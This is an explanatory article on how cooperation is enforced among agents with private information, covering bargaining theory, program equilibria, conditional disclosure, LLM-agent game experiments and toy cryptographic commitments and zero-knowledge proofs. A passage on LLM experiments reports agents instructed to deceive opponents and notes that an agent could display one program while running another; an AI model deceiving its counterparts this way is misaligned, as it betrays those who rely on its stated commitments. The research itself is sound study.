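# How Cooperation Is Enforced Among Agents With Private Information: Cryptographic Proofs, Hardware Attestation, Reputation and Signalling

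## Why agents with private information fail to cooperate

Agents often fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain from it. In this field, an agent is a person, firm or program that chooses its own actions to pursue its own goals. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call any situation a cooperation problem if agents could raise their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Their examples range from driving on a motorway to preparing for a pandemic. Usually some agent can gain by defecting, which means taking an action that benefits itself but reduces the joint gain.

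An enforcement mechanism is any arrangement that makes cooperating an agent's best choice, or makes defecting impossible. A familiar example is a contract backed by a court. Other mechanisms use cryptographic proofs, processors that report which program they are running, deposits that an agent can lose, reputation, or signals that a dishonest agent would not find worth sending. These mechanisms address different problems, because cooperation fails for two reasons.

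One reason is that an agent may be unable to commit to a future action. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car that wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car would make room if it could be sure that the first would keep moving and not settle in its lane, but the first car cannot commit to doing so. The other reason is that others may not believe what an agent tells them about its private information, such as its costs or intentions, because it has a motive to misstate it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) discuss both problems in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, citing the political scientist Fearon, who counted them among the reasons rational states go to war. A state may be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement, and it may gain by misrepresenting its military strength.

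### Hidden action and hidden information

In *The Economics of Agency* (1984), the economist Kenneth Arrow calls one of the two problems hidden action. It arises when one party does something that affects another, the other cannot observe it, and the result depends partly on chance. Without chance, the second party could work out the action from the result. A patient, for example, cannot check how diligently a physician has worked, and a bad recovery is weak evidence of carelessness because careful treatment sometimes fails too.

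In a hidden information problem, one party has observed something that the other has not. The other may see what the first party does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. Arrow's examples include life insurance, where customers may know better than the company how likely they are to die young. If everyone pays the same premium, high-risk customers buy more cover and low-risk customers buy less. Another example is a factory in a planned economy that conceals how much it could produce, because a modest target is easier to meet. Insurers call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden information "adverse selection", though Arrow thought these terms really applied only to special cases.

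An agent can fail to commit itself to cooperating even when everyone can see what it does, if defection has no consequences. Hidden action makes the problem worse because those who might otherwise punish a defector cannot see the defection.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the first failure is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor separately tempts to confess.

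*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2. Mutual defection, unlike mutual cooperation, is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. In the paper's experiments, recent LLM agents (programs that act through a large language model) also consistently defect when they play such games once.

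Both players in this game know all the payoffs and can predict exactly what the other will do, but this knowledge does not help them cooperate. Talking beforehand would not help either, because a promise to cooperate does not change the payoffs.

### A trade that does not happen

Most dealings are less symmetrical than this because one side moves first. For example, a buyer agent pays a seller agent 6 in advance for a service. The service is worth 10 to the buyer if the seller does it in full and 0 if the seller skimps. Full service costs the seller 4, and skimping costs it 1.

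| | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers in full | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 |
| Buyer pays, seller skimps | 0 − 6 = −6 | 6 − 1 = 5 | −1 |
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the buyer and seller will deal only once, and nobody else will hear of it. We can solve this game by working backward from the seller's choice. Once paid, the seller gets 2 for full service and 5 for skimping, so it skimps. The buyer foresees this and does not pay, because paying would leave it with −6 instead of 0. Because the seller is tempted to skimp, the two lose a joint gain of 6, including the 2 the seller could have earned honestly.

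The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume on two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because whoever received help first would have no reason to return it, and both lose their harvests. In *The Trust Paradox*, James (2001) analyses the same structure as a one-sided prisoner's dilemma, in which one party decides whether to trust and the other decides whether to honour or exploit that trust. Only the second party is tempted to defect. The first would cooperate if it expected the second to do the same, but it withholds trust because it can predict that the second will exploit it.

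Negotiating a different price does not help, because skimping cuts the seller's cost from 4 to 1 and so saves it 3 at any price. Changing the order of moves does not help either. If the seller delivers first, the buyer saves 6 by not paying, and a seller that foresees this will not deliver.

The buyer may not know what kind of seller it faces. Some sellers skimp whenever they gain from it. Others deliver in full, perhaps because they have no cheap version to offer, or because their dislike of cheating outweighs the 3 they would gain from it. Game theorists call what an agent privately knows about itself its type. If the buyer thinks the probability of full service is p, its expected payoff from paying is 4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6. The buyer pays only if this is at least zero, which means it must think full service is at least 60% likely.

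Suppose that half of all sellers are reliable and that the buyer knows this but cannot tell which ones. It would lose 1 on average by paying, so it buys from nobody, not even the reliable sellers. If seven in ten were reliable, the buyer would expect to gain 1 and would pay, and each skimper would collect 5 because enough of the other sellers were reliable. A reliable seller cannot distinguish itself by announcing that it is reliable, because a skimper can make the same announcement and would gain 5 from being believed, while the reliable seller would gain only 2.

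### What private information costs by itself

In this example, hidden information does harm by protecting sellers that would skimp. It can also prevent beneficial trades when nobody breaks a promise. Two traders that can enforce any agreement may still fail to reach one, because the buyer offers less than it would pay and the seller asks for more than it would accept, each hoping for a better deal.

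Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such cases, treats any set of trading rules as a mechanism in which agents send messages and the rules turn those messages into an outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written for that year's economics prize, sets out two requirements used throughout the field. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting its private information. It meets the participation constraint if no agent is worse off taking part than staying out. When agents are uncertain about each other's private information, both requirements apply to an agent's expected payoff, given its own private information.

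Real bargaining is full of bluff, but the revelation principle shows that any outcome impossible for mechanisms in which everyone tells the truth is impossible for every other form of bargaining too. Given any bargaining game and any equilibrium of it, including one with bluffing, we can build a new mechanism that asks each agent for its type and then does on its behalf what an agent of that type would have done in the old game. No agent gains by lying to the new mechanism, because it would then also have gained by changing its play in the old game, which would not have been in equilibrium.

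*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) uses this principle to prove the central negative result. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows its own valuation but only the range and probabilities of the other's. The ranges overlap, so trade is only sometimes worthwhile. If every value within each range is possible, no mechanism that is incentive compatible, voluntary and free of outside subsidy guarantees trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

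Suppose, for example, that the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c of giving up the object are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that some mechanism makes every worthwhile trade. A buyer with value v then gets the object with probability v, the chance that the seller's cost is below v. The buyer could claim a slightly lower value in the hope of paying less. To keep the buyer honest, the mechanism must let the buyer's expected gain grow with v at a rate equal to the probability of trading. That gain rises from zero to v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers need an average gain of 1/6. Keeping both honest therefore requires expected gains of 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, which is the smallest subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

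Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple game without a subsidy, in which a buyer and seller name prices simultaneously. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the average of the two. In the game's linear equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

The seller's formula balances a higher price against a lower chance of selling. Bids in this equilibrium are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises the ask slightly, the price of any trade that still happens rises by half the increase, but the seller loses sales to buyers who bid just above the old ask. Each of those sales would have earned the seller the ask minus c. The two effects balance when (3/4 − ask)/2 = ask − c, so the ask is 2c/3 + 1/4. The buyer's formula follows in the same way.

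For example, a seller with a cost of 0.40 asks about 0.52. A buyer with a value of 0.80 bids about 0.62, and they trade at about 0.57. A buyer with a value of 0.60 bids only 0.48, which is below the ask, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 0.20. In general, the bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4.

The size of the loss follows from the distribution of the gap g = v − c, which has density 1 − g for gaps between 0 and 1:

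- gains if every worthwhile trade took place: ∫ g(1 − g) dg from 0 to 1 = 1/6
- gains when only gaps of 1/4 or more lead to trade: ∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

The traders therefore secure 27/32 of the possible gains, about 84%. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any other voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining game does better in this case.

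A profit-seeking broker would make matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the broker earns the most by allowing trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2. That cuts the total gains to 1/12, half of what was possible, and the broker keeps half of what remains.

The 84% figure is for uniform distributions, and the share can be lower for others. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best mechanism secures at least half of the possible gains for any independent distributions of value and cost, and barely more than half for some. Earlier work had only placed the worst case between 32% and 74%. The 84% and one-half figures are both for the best mechanism, and agents can lose more if they use a worse one or settle into a worse equilibrium of a good one.

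The theorem does not apply when the buyer's lowest possible value exceeds the seller's highest possible cost, because a fixed price between the two lets them trade in every case. The service in the running example has a publicly known value of 10 and a cost of 4, so the agents can trade at a price of 6 without a bargaining problem. The theorem also need not hold when only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the case of a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, where a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. The proof assumes that the worth of the object to an agent does not depend on how much money the agent has. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop that assumption and find that efficient trade is possible when agents' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information.

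Adding agents can help or hurt. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a market where many buyers and sellers post prices becomes more efficient as traders join. But when a shared project, such as draining a marsh, needs everyone's agreement and each agent can understate what the project is worth to it, the chance of funding it falls towards zero as the group grows. The Academy connects this with economic history. Drainage and enclosure required unanimity in French villages but not in English ones, and the English carried them out much earlier.

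All these losses arise among agents that keep every agreement they make, so a better way to bind promises does not by itself recover them. The agents lack a way to show their values and costs instead of merely reporting them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the theorem's limit no longer applies when each agent can show this information on condition that the other does the same.

### Three ways to enforce cooperation

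James surveys the remedies economists have proposed for the one-sided dilemma (different preferences, explicit and implicit contracts, and repeated dealings) and observes that nearly all of them work by altering the game. An enforcement mechanism can alter the game by establishing a fact, removing an action, or changing the payoffs.

Several tools help agents establish facts about one another. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Remote attestation provides a hardware-signed report of which program is running inside a protected area of a processor. A costly signal lets others infer an agent's type, because an agent of the wrong type would not find it worth sending. Rating systems supply evidence of past conduct. In the running example, such tools can change the buyer's estimate, and a trade follows if a reliable seller raises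 it from 50% to at least 60%. They do not help a seller that has both the option and the motive to skimp, because the more the buyer learns about that seller, the less willing the buyer is to pay.

That seller has to lose either the option to skimp or the motive. A binding promise removes the option by fixing the agent's conduct in advance so that the agent cannot change it later. A cryptographic commitment fixes a single piece of data, a sealed value that its author can no longer change. Protected hardware can fix the behavior of a whole program, and a mediator can fix any decision that agents delegate to it. If the seller cannot skimp, it can only deliver in full or decline the deal. It delivers, the buyer pays, and they earn 2 and 4.

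Deposits, contracts and reputation don't prevent the seller from skimping, but they can deter it by making the seller lose more than the 3 that skimping saves. James works out the conditions for a contract in which the buyer monitors the seller and a third party punishes exploitation. With the payoffs used here, the penalty must exceed 3, and monitoring must cost the buyer less than 4, the buyer's whole gain. A bonus for good service could replace the penalty, but it would also have to exceed 3, leaving the buyer less than 1 to spend on monitoring. Reputation needs no penalty clause, because a seller that skimps loses future customers.

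Most working arrangements combine these effects, because a restriction helps little if the other side cannot see it. A seller that has secretly made itself unable to skimp looks to the buyer like any other seller. If the buyer still thinks the chance of full service is one half, the buyer keeps its 6.

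## Conditional promises and conditional disclosure

Suppose agents could bind themselves to any rule of conduct, let others read that rule, and prove any true fact about themselves. No existing tool lets them do all of this, but what they could achieve is a useful benchmark for real tools.

In the trading example, one readable promise of full service from the seller is enough. Even a seller that would have skimped makes it, because it earns 2 with the trade and 0 without it. The buyer therefore does not need to know the seller's type.

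The prisoner's dilemma is harder because both players have a reason to defect. A player that commits to cooperating unconditionally gets 0, since the other player then defects and gets 3. A player therefore needs a promise that depends on what the other player has promised.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz modelled such promises as computer programs. Each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it chooses an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player gains by submitting a different one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, illustrate the idea with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players that submit CliqueBot get 2 each. If one player switches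 to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs equilibria can support. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. He showed that program equilibria can support any payoffs the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

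In 2010 Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet replaced the programs with abstract commitment devices, which choose an agent's action according to the devices the others submit. Their model also lets agents play without committing, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes. Françoise Forges extended the theory to agents with private information in 2013. Her agents cannot prove their types, so her equilibria must still be incentive compatible, as DiGiovanni and Clifton point out. An agent can always submit the device that another type would have submitted, and nobody can tell. The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit on bargaining therefore applies even when commitment is perfect.

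### When silence is bad news

Agents may be able to prove facts but unable to make binding commitments. In what economists call verifiable disclosure, an agent may stay silent but cannot prove anything false. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this can be enough to make agents reveal all their private information.

Suppose a seller's service is equally likely to be worth 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, and competing buyers pay whatever they expect it to be worth. If no seller disclosed anything, the price would be 6, so sellers worth 8 or 10 would do better to prove their value. Buyers would then infer that a silent seller is worth 2, 4 or 6, and the price without proof would fall to 4. The seller worth 6 would now disclose, which would lower the price to 3, and then the seller worth 4 would disclose too. Only the seller worth 2 has no reason to disclose, so buyers can infer its value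 from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling can stop early if buyers are unsure whether a seller has any proof to show, or if proof is costly, because silence then has an innocent explanation. It can also stop early if the buyer has only a few possible responses. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, describe a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the buyer takes the add-on only if expected quality is at least 3/4. Suppose the seller profits only from the add-on. If the seller always proves the exact quality, it sells the add-on a quarter of the time. If it instead proves only that quality is at least 1/2, whenever that is true, the buyer expects quality of 3/4 and takes the add-on, which happens half of the time.

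The buyer in the running example can only pay 6 or refuse. When seven in ten sellers are reliable, there is one equilibrium in which the buyer pays without proof, so reliable sellers gain nothing by proving their type and the skimpers stay hidden. In another, every reliable seller discloses and the buyer refuses the rest. The buyer's expected gain is 1 in the first equilibrium and 2.8 in the second, but the ability to disclose does not guarantee that the agents will reach the second.

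An agent may also lose by revealing its private information. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases in which the other side, once fully informed, would set terms that leave the agent no better off than walking away. For example, a seller that proves its cost is exactly 4 invites an offer barely above 4. In some equilibria, the agent does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

### An inspection that reveals too much

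DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which a country could prevent a war by proving its strength but refuses. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory worth 1. If country 2 rejects the offer, they fight, and the winner takes everything. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and only country 2 knows which.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, solves the example in general terms. Suppose a strong country 2 would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 then expects 0.6 from war and rejects any smaller share, while a weak one accepts 0.2.

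Country 1 can offer 0.6, which both types accept, and keep 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2 instead, a weak country 2 accepts, leaving country 1 with 0.8, but a strong one fights, leaving country 1 with 1 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2. If q is the probability that country 2 is strong, the low offer earns 0.8 − 0.6q on average, which is more than 0.4 whenever q is below 2/3. So if country 1 thinks the two types are equally likely, it makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

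A strong country 2 could admit inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows that this point is in one of two places. If country 1 makes a sneak attack on the right place, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.15. If it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.2. Country 1 would not attack blindly, since it would lose 0.05 on average, but it would attack after an inspection. The possible outcomes with a strong country 2 are as follows.

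| | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, war | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Inspection, share of 0.6, then a sneak attack | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Inspection in return for a binding promise of 0.7 and no attack | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Country 2 prefers war to an unconditional inspection, so its strength stays hidden. In the last row, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has already bound itself to a fair share and to leaving the weak point alone. Both countries then do better than they would in a war.

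If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would not need the condition. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face the same difficulty when they can prove something about themselves only by handing over their source code or all the parameters of a neural network.

### The conditional disclosure theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise the solution in the last row. Each agent submits a commitment device that sets the agent's action and determines to whom the agent proves its type. Both can depend on the devices the others submit. The agents can also act on a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss.

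The theorem concerns plans that give every agent an action for each combination of types. Take one agent, and write t for its type, o for the other agents' types, and μ(t, o) for the actions in the plan. Let u be this agent's payoff when its true type is t, and let E be the average over the values of o that it thinks possible. Payoffs X(t) can meet three conditions:

- **Feasible:** some plan delivers them, so X(t) = E[u(μ(t, o))].
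- **Interim individually rational:** the others have a punishment τ(o), which may depend on their own types but not on t, such that X(t) ≥ E[u(a, τ(o))] for every type t and every action a the agent could take. "Interim" means that the agent knows its own type but not the others'.
- **Incentive compatible:** X(t) ≥ E[u(μ(s, o))] for every type t and every false type s that the agent could report.

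Payoffs that meet the first two conditions for every agent are equilibrium payoffs, whether or not they meet the third. To reach them, every agent submits a device with these rules:

1. Prove my type to each agent that submitted the matching device, and to no one else.
2. If all the others submitted the matching device, do my part of μ.
3. If one of them submitted anything else, do my part of the punishment τ against it.

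The first step of the proof is to show that the devices have the information they need. If all devices match, every agent has proved its type to every other agent, so they can follow μ. If one agent deviates, the others have still proved their types to one another, so they can carry out the punishment τ(o), which does not depend on the deviator's type. Whatever the deviator's device does, the result is some action a against τ(o). By the second condition, this earns the deviator no more than X(t), so it has no reason to deviate.

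Conversely, every equilibrium payoff is feasible and interim individually rational. If the others could not hold an agent down to its proposed payoff, the agent could gain by submitting a device that ignores theirs and takes its best action.

In Forges's version, a weak country could submit the strong country's device and receive the strong country's share, so the equilibrium has to satisfy the third condition, which rules this out. In the new version, the matching device proves the agent's actual type, and the other devices apply μ to the proven types. A weak country that submits the matching device gets the weak country's share, and one that submits anything else faces the punishment. It cannot obtain μ(s, o), so the proof doesn't need to compare that payoff with X(t).

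The devices must also not disclose private information to a deviator. The second condition assumes that the deviator does not know o, and a deviator that did might find a better reply to the punishment. Country 1, for example, could submit a device that collects the inspectors' report and then attacks. In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes proposed devices that disclose types unconditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton observe that unconditional disclosure leaves the punishing agent open to exploitation and supports fewer payoffs.

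In the bargaining game described earlier, the buyer with a value of 0.60 and the seller with a cost of 0.40 failed to trade. With these devices, the two can prove both numbers and trade at 0.50, and each gains 0.10. If either submits a different device, they don't trade and both get 0. Applying the same rule to every pair brings about every worthwhile trade.

### Programs that need not match

Devices that cooperate only with exact copies are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs can follow the same rule and still fail to match, for example if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Peters and Szentes made a similar criticism of the devices of Kalai and his colleagues, and it applies equally to the devices in the conditional disclosure theorem. Agents would have to agree on the exact device in advance.

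Researchers have found two ways to relax this requirement. One is to let programs prove things about each other. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, the reasoning looks circular, because each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will.

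Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement. A proof that both copies cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists, and both copies find it if the limit on proof length is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, verified this result and many others in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. DupocBot cannot be exploited, because a sound proof system never proves that a defector will cooperate. But the proof search takes far too much computation to run, so Duclaux and colleagues had to prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

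The other way is simulation. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright, which ends the chain, and every program above it copies that cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a player that always defects against this program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. This is less than the 2 from cooperating if ε is below one half.

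DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this program to private information. Their version discloses its type and follows the plan if the other programs do the same, however those programs are written. This gives only an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game by deviating. For ε = 0.01, the limit is about 2% of that payoff. The program also sometimes discloses to a deviator or punishes a program that would have cooperated.

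It relies on a shared source of randomness to decide when the simulations stop. Cooper and colleagues show that such a source lets simulating programs reach essentially all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, for any number of players. They also prove that simulation cannot reach all of those payoffs without shared randomness.

### Unfair bargains and threats

The folk theorems show that good outcomes are possible, but they also allow many bad ones. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a library of eight programs, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. They found one group of equilibria in which the players always cooperate, and another in which they always defect. In a third group, the players choose programs at random, both cooperate with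 probability 11/18, and each earns 1.5 on average.

They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation with the eight-program library, and 97.5% did with a ten-program library. This suggests that selection can favor the good equilibria, at least when agents have many chances to change programs, but it doesn't help agents that choose a program only once.

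Some efficient equilibria are unequal, and the mechanism that enforces an equal split enforces them just as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player can submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time with a program that always cooperates, and defects against any other program. The other player's best reply is to always cooperate, which earns it 1.2 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection, while the first player gets 2.4.

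Binding promises can also make otherwise empty threats credible. Country 1 would not normally attack blindly, because it would lose 0.05 on average. But it could bind itself to go to war and attack blindly unless country 2 accepts a share of 0.55. A strong country 2 would then expect only 0.525 from refusing, since it would have an even chance of losing 0.15 in the attack. It would therefore accept 0.55, even though it could have secured 0.6 by fighting an opponent that had made no such promise. The theorem covers such extortion too, because the definition of interim individual rationality doesn't limit how much agents may lose by carrying out a punishment.

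Threats can also be incompatible. If the buyer in the running example binds itself to pay no more than 5 while the seller binds itself to accept no less than 9, they lose a trade worth 6. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents with their devices would still need to coordinate on a plan, or be flexible about which one they follow.

### Experiments with LLM agents

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and the ability to make conditional commitments that their theorem requires. Experimenters have since created these conditions artificially by having LLM agents write or interpret strategies that others can read.

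In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They gave twelve models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better.

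They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's current code, and after each match the agents could study their opponent's program and rewrite their own. The researchers ran ten series of ten matches for each pairing, with some agents instructed to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive when it was advantageous. The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. In a simulated population playing the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could become established. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

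This is weak evidence for program equilibrium, because each match lasted many rounds and players could also reward and punish each other's past moves. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) avoids this problem by using single decisions and strategies written in ordinary prose. An LLM reads both players' strategies and decides whether one player shares 60 units equally or takes them all. Glass ran all 81 pairings of nine strategies, including each strategy against itself, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the decisions. A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with those who would share with it, scored highest with 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1 and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models each agreed with at least 78 of the 81 decisions, so the result does not depend much on which model interprets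 the strategies.

The outcome depends on how the model resolves a circular condition like DupocBot's. When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text, and the model returned sharing. The outcome also depends on which strategies are common at the start. In Glass's population model with strong selection, about 80% of starting mixtures led to a population that punishes unconditional sharers, and the rest led to one that protects them. A population that always takes is also an equilibrium.

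Both experiments guarantee that each agent plays the strategy it shows. Outside these experiments, an agent could show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if every player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent, equilibria without randomisation can support only the outcomes they support in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

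## Cryptographic proofs and joint computation

An agent that shows its program to another agent reveals everything in it, and proves little if it can run a different program instead. Cryptography partly solves both problems. An agent can commit to a rule without revealing it, and later prove that a result follows from that rule. Several agents can also compute a result from their private information without revealing that information to anyone.

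### Sealing a value

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The sender publishes a number computed from a secret value and a random number, and later opens the commitment by revealing both. The commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can work out the value from the published number, and binding, meaning the sender cannot open it to a different value.

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) describes a way to commit to a single bit using remainders. In a small version, the numbers 2 and 3 are public. To commit to a 0, the sender picks a secret exponent from 1 to 10, raises 2 to that exponent, and publishes the remainder after division by 23. To commit to a 1, the sender does the same with 3.

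Suppose the sender commits to 0 with the exponent 5. Since 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, the sender publishes 9. But 3² is also 9, so an observer cannot tell whether the 9 stands for a 0 with the exponent 5 or a 1 with the exponent 2. The same is true of every number the sender might publish.

To cheat, the sender would have to find the other exponent. That is easy with the small numbers used here, but with very large primes no known method does it in a feasible time on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer probably could, and the scheme would then need a different hard problem. In this example, 3 is the remainder of 2⁸. A sender who knew the matching exponent in the full-size version could open every commitment either way, so the two public numbers must come from a source of randomness that the sender does not control.

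### A zero-knowledge proof by hand

A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and the prover follows the steps, the checker accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, the checker rejects, except with a negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Suppose a seller wants to prove to a buyer that it knows which power of 2 gives the remainder 9, without revealing that the exponent is 5. A protocol that Claus Schnorr published in 1991 does this in four steps:

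1. The seller picks a random number, here 4, keeps it secret and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The buyer picks a random challenge from 1 to 11, here 2.
3. The seller multiplies the challenge by its secret exponent and adds its random number, which gives 2 × 5 + 4 = 14. Powers of 2 repeat after every 11 steps, so it sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 3.
4. The buyer raises 2 to the power of the answer and gets 8. It then multiplies the seller's first message by 9 raised to the challenge, 16 × 9² = 1296, which also leaves 8. The two match, so the buyer accepts.

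The protocol is complete because both calculations in the last step produce 2 raised to the same total exponent.

The proof is sound because a seller that could answer two different challenges after the same first message could calculate the exponent from its answers. In the example, the correct answer is 3 for a challenge of 2 and would be 2 for a challenge of 4. Raising the challenge by 2 therefore changes the answer by −1, which is the same as 10 because only remainders after division by 11 count. Dividing 10 by 2 gives the exponent, 5. A seller that does not know the exponent can therefore prepare for at most one of the 11 challenges, and in the full-size version its chance of passing is negligible.

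The buyer could write the whole conversation alone by picking the challenge 2 and the answer 3, then working backward to the first message that fits, 16. Conversations written this way are just as likely as real ones, so a real one reveals nothing about the exponent. A real conversation convinces the buyer only because the seller had to send its first message before seeing the challenge. This argument assumes that the buyer picks its challenge at random. In practice, provers often compute the challenge by scrambling their earlier messages with a fixed public function, which lets them send the whole proof at once.

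Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers extended the protocol in 1994 to let a prover show that it knows at least one of several exponents without showing which. The prover runs one copy of the protocol for each exponent and may choose the challenges itself, as long as they add up to a number the checker picks. It can write all but one of the copies backward, as the buyer did above. The required sum then determines the challenge for the last copy, which the prover can answer only if it knows that exponent.

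### A hidden reserve price

A seller may want to commit to a price without announcing it, because the price can reveal the seller's cost. If a buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a seller with cost c earns the most on average by charging (1 + c)/2. A buyer who knows this and sees a price of 0.70 can infer that the cost is 0.40.

The traditional solution is a trusted mediator. Canetti and colleagues retell how Goethe left the secret minimum price for one of his works with his lawyer while his publisher made a bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much.

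Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can replace the lawyer. Suppose the seller in the running example does not know what its service is worth to the buyer and sets a hidden price of 6. Both agents know that prices and values are whole numbers from 0 to 15.

1. The seller writes 6 in binary, as 0110, and sends a commitment to each of the four bits.
2. The buyer reports what the service is worth to it.
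3. If the report is at least 6, the seller opens the commitments, and the buyer checks them and pays 6. If the report is lower, the seller proves that the price is higher than the report, without opening anything.

The buyer has no reason to misreport, because its report determines whether they trade but not what it pays. This depends on the commitments being binding. Otherwise, a seller that heard a report of 10 could claim that the price had been 10 all along.

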